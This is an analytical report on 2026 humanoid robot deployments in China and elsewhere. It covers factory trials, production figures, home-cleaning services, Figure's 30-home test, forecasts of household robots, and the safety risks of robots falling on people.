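In April, Li Long expected the number of G2s at Longcheer to reach 100 by the third quarter of 2026. AgiBot announced the same number and date but did not make clear whether all 100 would work for Longcheer.

Neither company appears to have announced that it reached the target. Eight robots were at work in May, and AgiBot sent at least one more to the Nanchang factory on 28 June, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). When Gasgoo reviewed the project on 24 November, it still mentioned only the eight. The companies broadcast eight robots for six days and would probably have publicised a hundred, so the expansion has most likely taken longer than planned.

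Set-up time may be part of the reason. If a workstation uses two robots, as the June numbers suggest, 92 more robots would fill 46 stations. At one to two weeks per station, setting them all up from July to September would have taken four to seven teams working without a break. Longcheer may also have wanted to see the robots match human speed before buying more.

AgiBot also announced a plan on that scale in August 2025, when it said nearly 100 A2-Ws, an earlier wheeled model, would work full-time at a car-parts factory in Mianyang, Sichuan. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) puts the deal at tens of millions of yuan, or at least about 200,000 yuan per robot. A customer's agreement to pay for that many robots is stronger evidence of demand than an expansion target, but it doesn't show how well the robots worked.

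A shortage of robots can't explain the delay at Longcheer. AgiBot has increased its production very quickly:

| Date | Total robots built |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,000 |
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| March 2026 | 10,000 |
| June 2026 | 15,000 |
| September 2026 | 20,000 |

These totals cover all of AgiBot's robots, including four-legged ones. The market research firm Omdia counted 5,168 humanoids shipped by AgiBot in 2025 and ranked it first in the world, although Unitree's own figure for that year is slightly higher. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly two billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026), while Unitree's was 1.15 billion.

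AgiBot has also forecast shipments of 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. It built about 15,000 in the first nine months, so it would need at least 25,000 more in the last three. This looks out of reach, because AgiBot has been taking about three months to build 5,000.

Only a small part of this output goes to factories. Zhang reports that AgiBot expects to deliver more than 1,000 robots in total by the end of the year to chip makers, car-parts suppliers, warehouses and commercial services. Even if all of them went to factories, they would amount to less than a tenth of the number AgiBot built between January and September. An AgiBot executive told the Shanghai government's website that the main bottleneck is now finding more uses that make commercial sense, rather than manufacturing capacity.

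In October AgiBot introduced a measure, "Worken", that is meant to replace shipment counts. It combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and their output efficiency. AgiBot is trying it out at Longcheer. Regular Worken figures from Longcheer would be more informative than another production milestone, especially if AgiBot also published the number of hours in which the robots needed human help.

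Entertainment customers have deployed robots faster. In September, more than 300 AgiBot robots started work at a theme park in Zhuhai, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). That is nearly 40 times as many as took part in the June run at Longcheer.

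## Household work and robots among the public

AgiBot's tablet robots repeat one job, and engineers have to retrain them for the next. A household robot would need to switch between jobs all day. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, suggested a test for this ability at a forum in 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *Yearender* (2025). He said the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids would come when a robot could complete about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place just by following spoken or written instructions.

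Josef Chen reports that Unitree defined the test a little differently on a slide it showed to visitors in November 2026, as 80% success on 80% of unseen tasks. A robot could meet that standard with only 64% success overall (0.8 × 0.8) if it always failed at the remaining tasks. A robot that met either standard would be a big advance on those that need retraining for every task, but a family that gave it ten chores a day would still have to redo at least two of them on average.

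### How the forecast moved

In June 2025 Wang expected robots to be able to do household jobs such as tidying rooms and delivering items "within the next year or two", according to Xinhua's *Unitree Robotics shares vision for China's robot revolution* (2025). At a conference in Tianjin that month, Wang thought humanoids might enter homes on a large scale by the following year, but added that household work wasn't realistic for them yet, according to Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025).

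In August 2026 Wang said the breakthrough could take two to three years at the fastest, and five or even ten at the slowest. At the same conference a year earlier, his longest estimate was five years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*.

These forecasts don't all cover the same thing. Tidying a room is much easier than handling 80% of whatever people ask, and the June 2025 forecast could still come true by mid-2027. The forecasts for the breakthrough are easier to compare. The longest estimate has doubled and the shortest is still two to three years, as it was on Unitree's 2025 slide, so a year of rapid progress has not brought the expected date any closer.

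Wang's longer forecast is probably sincere, because he gave it the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when investors would have preferred optimism. Other people in the industry have similar expectations. Observers at a robot fair in March thought widespread household work might be about a decade away, according to the Hangzhou government's *Robots take stage at Hangzhou embodied AI conference*. Gong (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, an article for the People's Daily Overseas Edition, reports that the industry expects robots to do a few simpler jobs in ordinary homes within three to five years, including patrolling the home, fetching things, basic tidying and non-medical help for older people.

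### Why a home is harder than a factory

Wang Qian, who runs X Square Robot, says a factory may repeat one action 10,000 times under the same conditions, while a home may need 10,000 different actions once each, according to Huanqiu's *直面家庭场景考题,自变量发布新一代自研具身智能基础模型WALL-B*. This exaggerates a little, since people make their beds every day, but even daily repetition is slow. A robot that makes one bed a day would need ten months to complete the 300 attempts without a failure that would show its failure rate is below about 1%, whereas AgiBot's eight robots in Nanchang did 300 tasks in 18 minutes.

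Homes also differ, so a robot that works in one flat may not work in another. The robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan told Gong that companies can't train a separate system for every household. Training in simulators is cheap, but they reproduce the behaviour of soft objects poorly, and a home is full of duvets, clothes and rubbish bags.

Even to bring someone a glass of water, a robot has to recognise the glass, grip it without breaking it, avoid obstacles and hand it over. A People's Daily commentary, *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), points out that a mistake at any step could hurt someone. It also mentions toys on the floor, passing pets, and older people whose instructions are hard to follow.

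A factory can reduce these difficulties by fixing the position of every tray and keeping people out of the robot's reach. Few families would rearrange their home like this, and a robot that helps an older person out of a chair has to touch that person. Factories can also record their robots all day for training, while a family may not want cameras in the bedroom.

Some companies are therefore starting outside private homes. At an exhibition in Wuzhen in November 2026, Gong watched two wheeled humanoids make a bed together. Each held a corner of the duvet, and if one lost its grip, the other waited. Their maker plans to gain experience in hotels, laundries and care homes before moving into private ones. Hotels seem a sensible compromise because they have hundreds of similar beds and the guests are usually out.

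### Three hours with a cleaner and an engineer

Since March 2026, X Square has offered a home cleaning service in Shenzhen with 58.com, a household services platform, and it added Beijing on 21 April, according to Newsgd's *Chinese companies roll out human-robot home cleaning services* (2026). For 149 yuan, the customer gets three hours of cleaning by a person and a wheeled robot with two arms, and an engineer comes with them. This is the best-documented paid home trial by a Chinese company in 2026, though X Square doesn't appear to have published a success rate or the number of interventions.

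China Daily (2026) describes a visit in Shenzhen in which the robot arranged shoes, cleared tables, picked up toys and put books on a shelf. It then wiped surfaces, cleaned a litter box, helped the cleaner fold duvets and took out the rubbish. One customer scattered rubbish around the living room to test the robot, and told Newsgd that it found and binned even small chicken bones.

The robot is very slow, though. *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026) describes a visit booked by the news service Yicai, during which the robot took about six minutes to arrange four books and seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened. If a person needs 20 seconds for the books, the robot worked at about 6% of a human pace, far slower than even UBTech's Walker S2. X Square's robot also can't sweep, mop or clean awkward corners, and its movements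 can become shaky when the network connection is poor.

Still, Lin Meiqiong, a cleaner who works with one of the robots in Beijing, said it had "reduced the workload a bit", according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026). But that doesn't include the work of the engineer who supervises the robot. With one supervisor per robot, any robot slower than a person requires more labour than it saves.

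The price is weak evidence that customers value the robot's work. Hu found that an ordinary cleaner on the same platform costs about as much, so the robot and the engineer are effectively free. Liang (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, also says that 149 yuan corresponds to a complete clean by a person. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* reports that a three-hour session initially cost 74 yuan, about half the price of a normal clean. At that price, customers would have saved money even if they ignored the robot.

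Curiosity also explains many of the bookings. The supervisor on Hu's visit said most customers were interested in the robots themselves, including families who wanted their children to see one and people who wanted to film it. The supervisor said there had been more than 400 orders by late May, while AFP reported about 200 households two weeks later. The figures may differ because some households booked more than once or because some orders had not yet been carried out.

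At 400 visits of three hours each, the robots would have spent up to 1,200 hours in homes, more than twice the roughly 510 robot-hours of AgiBot's June run. That is plenty of time to measure how often they finish a job and how often the engineer steps in. Those rates would be more useful than another list of chores, even if they were embarrassing at first.

X Square probably does collect something like them, because the visits are partly meant to gather data. In an interview with Wen (2026), in *机器人进家庭*, Gan Ruyi, who leads the company's algorithm work, acknowledges complaints that the robots are slow and noisy. Gan says that real users "don't live by a script" and that the company wants to find out where its robots fail. According to Gan, the robot blurs its recordings before they leave the machine. Liang adds that the robot stays off unless the customer agrees to its use.

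Liang also writes that a home robot may need remote help, may put slippers in the kitchen, and may stop to "think" halfway through wiping a table. If X Square's engineers sometimes help remotely, a customer could easily mistake teleoperation for the robot's own skill.

Another company planned a trial that was not part of a cleaning service. In June, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that Hubei Giga World Robot would send 100 humanoids to households in Wuhan for free, starting in the third quarter. Because the robots are free, the trial can't show whether families would pay for them. It could show how well they work if the company publishes results from ordinary days as well as good ones.

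### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The most informative measurements so far come from Figure, an American company. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its legged humanoid tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure had not collected data in these homes, and its training for these chores had not included the toys, towels or bedding used in the test. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to ifanr's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

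Figure's scoring was strict. In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit. If a person stepped in even once for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. The result is more useful than most because it covers whole chores and has a clear definition of success.

A whole chore is demanding because the robot has to get every step right. If it tidied living rooms at its average success rate, and each of the 14 toys was equally difficult, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. To tidy the whole room successfully 80% of the time, it would have to handle each toy correctly about 98.4% of the time, which means making fewer than half as many mistakes.

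Most of the success came from recordings of people. Figure's model, Helix 2.5, learned from a large collection of them before training on the three chores. A version that skipped this first stage but had the same training on the chores succeeded in only 9% of attempts. So robots can learn a lot from people without anyone steering a robot through every example, which is encouraging for Chinese companies with similar plans. Gan, however, told Wen that more data won't guarantee a breakthrough. The recordings also have to cover the right tasks and include failures and surprises.

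Figure calls the test "zero-shot", meaning that the robot hadn't practised in these homes, but it had practised all three chores elsewhere. Wang's test would also require new chores, so Figure's 56% doesn't put it 24 percentage points away from passing. If the results are accurate, Helix 2.5 can generalise to some extent, because it coped with 30 new homes, although some competitors say it doesn't generalise at all, according to GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Liu Shaoshan's view is more reasonable than theirs. Liu told Gong that the result shows progress but still needs independent verification and is well short of commercial reliability.

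The robot's speed was uneven. In Figure's videos it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, and when it missed the last object, it tried again from another angle. But four towels took it more than five minutes, according to Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At its laboratory pace, Xiaomi's robot would have needed a little over three minutes for the same number. Slowness matters less at home than on an assembly line because nobody is waiting for the robot to finish, but failure matters more. At a 56% success rate per chore, a robot that did three chores a day would get all of them right on about 18% of days.

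Results in simulated homes are lower still. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the effect of its movements and checks whether things are going as expected. It succeeded in 36.1% of attempts at a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kitchen tasks, compared with about 17% for an earlier model, π0.5. In tests on physical robots, *From Foundation to Application* (2026) found that success fell when the robot started from a different position and had to handle new objects. A robot in a home would constantly face these conditions.

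### A bottle of water

Josef Chen heard about a less formal experiment at Unitree in November. The host of the visit said that Wang Xingxing had asked a G1 running GPT-6, a general AI model from OpenAI, to fetch a bottle of water from another room, and that the robot had done so slowly.

This comes closer to Wang's test than anything the G1s did at the gala. The robot had to understand a request, go to another room, find the bottle and pick it up. GPT-6 presumably worked out the steps, while Unitree's own software kept the robot balanced. But one success can't rule out a very high failure rate, and the story comes from the company. It's unclear how well the robot already knew the rooms or how many attempts it needed.

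A benchmark from October, *LIVIN* (2026), makes the story easier to believe. It placed a simulated humanoid in digital copies of real, lived-in homes and had it pick things up, push and pull objects, open things, and carry out longer chores. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in all four kinds of task. Ψ0, a model made for controlling robots, completed no tasks without further training. Each model had only three attempts per task, always from the same starting point, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a general model does seem able to supply some of the "brain" that Unitree's robots lack.

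It is less likely to solve the problem of touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Wang as saying that robots' movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". Even if a model correctly predicts that the bottle is in the kitchen, the robot can still knock it over.

### Drinks for journalists and a companion for sale

Serving drinks at an event is easier than fetching them at home. In November 2026, seven AlphaBot robots from the Shenzhen company Ai² Robotics served journalists for seven days at the media centre of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) says they operated "reliably", but doesn't report how many drinks they served or spilled, or how often people intervened.

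If all seven robots really ran for all seven days without a failure, those 49 robot-days would put the failure rate below about 6% per robot per day at 95% confidence. That's a decent result for a café. The job has a lot in common with loading tablets, since the cups and bottles are presumably the same all week. But customers are less predictable than a conveyor belt, so the café is better evidence than the gala that robots can work around strangers. In a home, the robots would also have to handle hundreds of other objects, without a technician there to help.

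UBTech's U1 avoids most of these difficulties because it is mainly meant to keep people company. It has lifelike skin, holds conversations and is designed to recognise the user's emotions, according to UBTECH (2026). Prices start at 119,800 yuan for a version with only part of a torso. In the press release, UBTech mentions "premium domestic service" among possible uses but doesn't describe the robot doing any housework.

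UBTech reported 13,361 orders at the launch. At the starting price, they would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan, more than the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Not every order will become a sale, but the number suggests that people may buy humanoids for their homes well before the robots can do the cleaning, because a companion can be slow and doesn't have to pick anything up.

Household robots could also cause emotional harm. UBTech plans to donate 100 robots in 2026 that copy the faces and voices of particular people, for users such as older people who live alone or children separated from their parents. The People's Daily commentary warns that older people and children can become emotionally dependent on human-like robots. It calls for informed consent from families or guardians and an off switch on every robot. A child who believes a robot is an absent parent could be harmed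 even if the robot works perfectly.

### When a robot falls on someone

At the gala, robots fought with staffs a short distance from children. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney says this tested precise movement and safety. It did, but only with children who had rehearsed, whereas a visitor's toddler might grab a robot's leg.

A much smaller incident at a public event in 2025 worried Wang. A customer's robot that used Unitree's platform stepped on a little girl's shoe. It missed her foot and didn't fall over, but Wang told the conference in Tianjin that "even that is a major red flag", and that safety may be more critical than technology when robots work close to people. This incident and the mishaps at the 2026 Beijing half marathon show the kinds of mistake that a rehearsed stage act is designed to avoid. They don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how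 many hours robots spend near the public.

A fall can be dangerous even if the robot isn't very heavy. If a standing robot topples like a rigid pole, the top of its head reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gh)

where h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, this is about 6 metres per second, or 22 km/h. With a mass of 35 kg, the robot hits the floor with about 220 joules of energy, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from just over three metres.

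If the top of the falling robot struck the head of a child 90 cm tall, it would be moving at about 3.4 metres per second, with the energy of the same bowling ball dropped from one metre. A 70 kg robot as tall as the Walker S2, at 1.76 metres, would have more than four times as much energy at that point. A real robot isn't a rigid pole, and may land more gently if it bends its knees or puts out an arm. But it may also be moving when it trips. A G1 running at four metres per second, as at the gala, has 280 joules of kinetic energy before it starts to fall.

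An emergency stop doesn't solve this. A legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person in danger. Wheels are therefore a sensible choice for X Square, although the engineer had to help the robot into the flat that AFP visited. A wheeled robot can still hit someone with an arm or spill hot tea on them.

Some international standards already apply. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Neither standard suits legged humanoids well, because these robots have to balance actively. By 2025 an ISO group was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that do this, but it is for workplaces and wouldn't settle what is safe in a home.

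In June 2026 Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that the industry still had no recognised safety standards of its own and that robots needed people nearby who could stop them. In its November commentary, the People's Daily was still calling for product standards and independent testing of household robots in China. It also called for liability rules to be settled in advance, such as who is responsible if an older person falls and the robot doesn't call for help.
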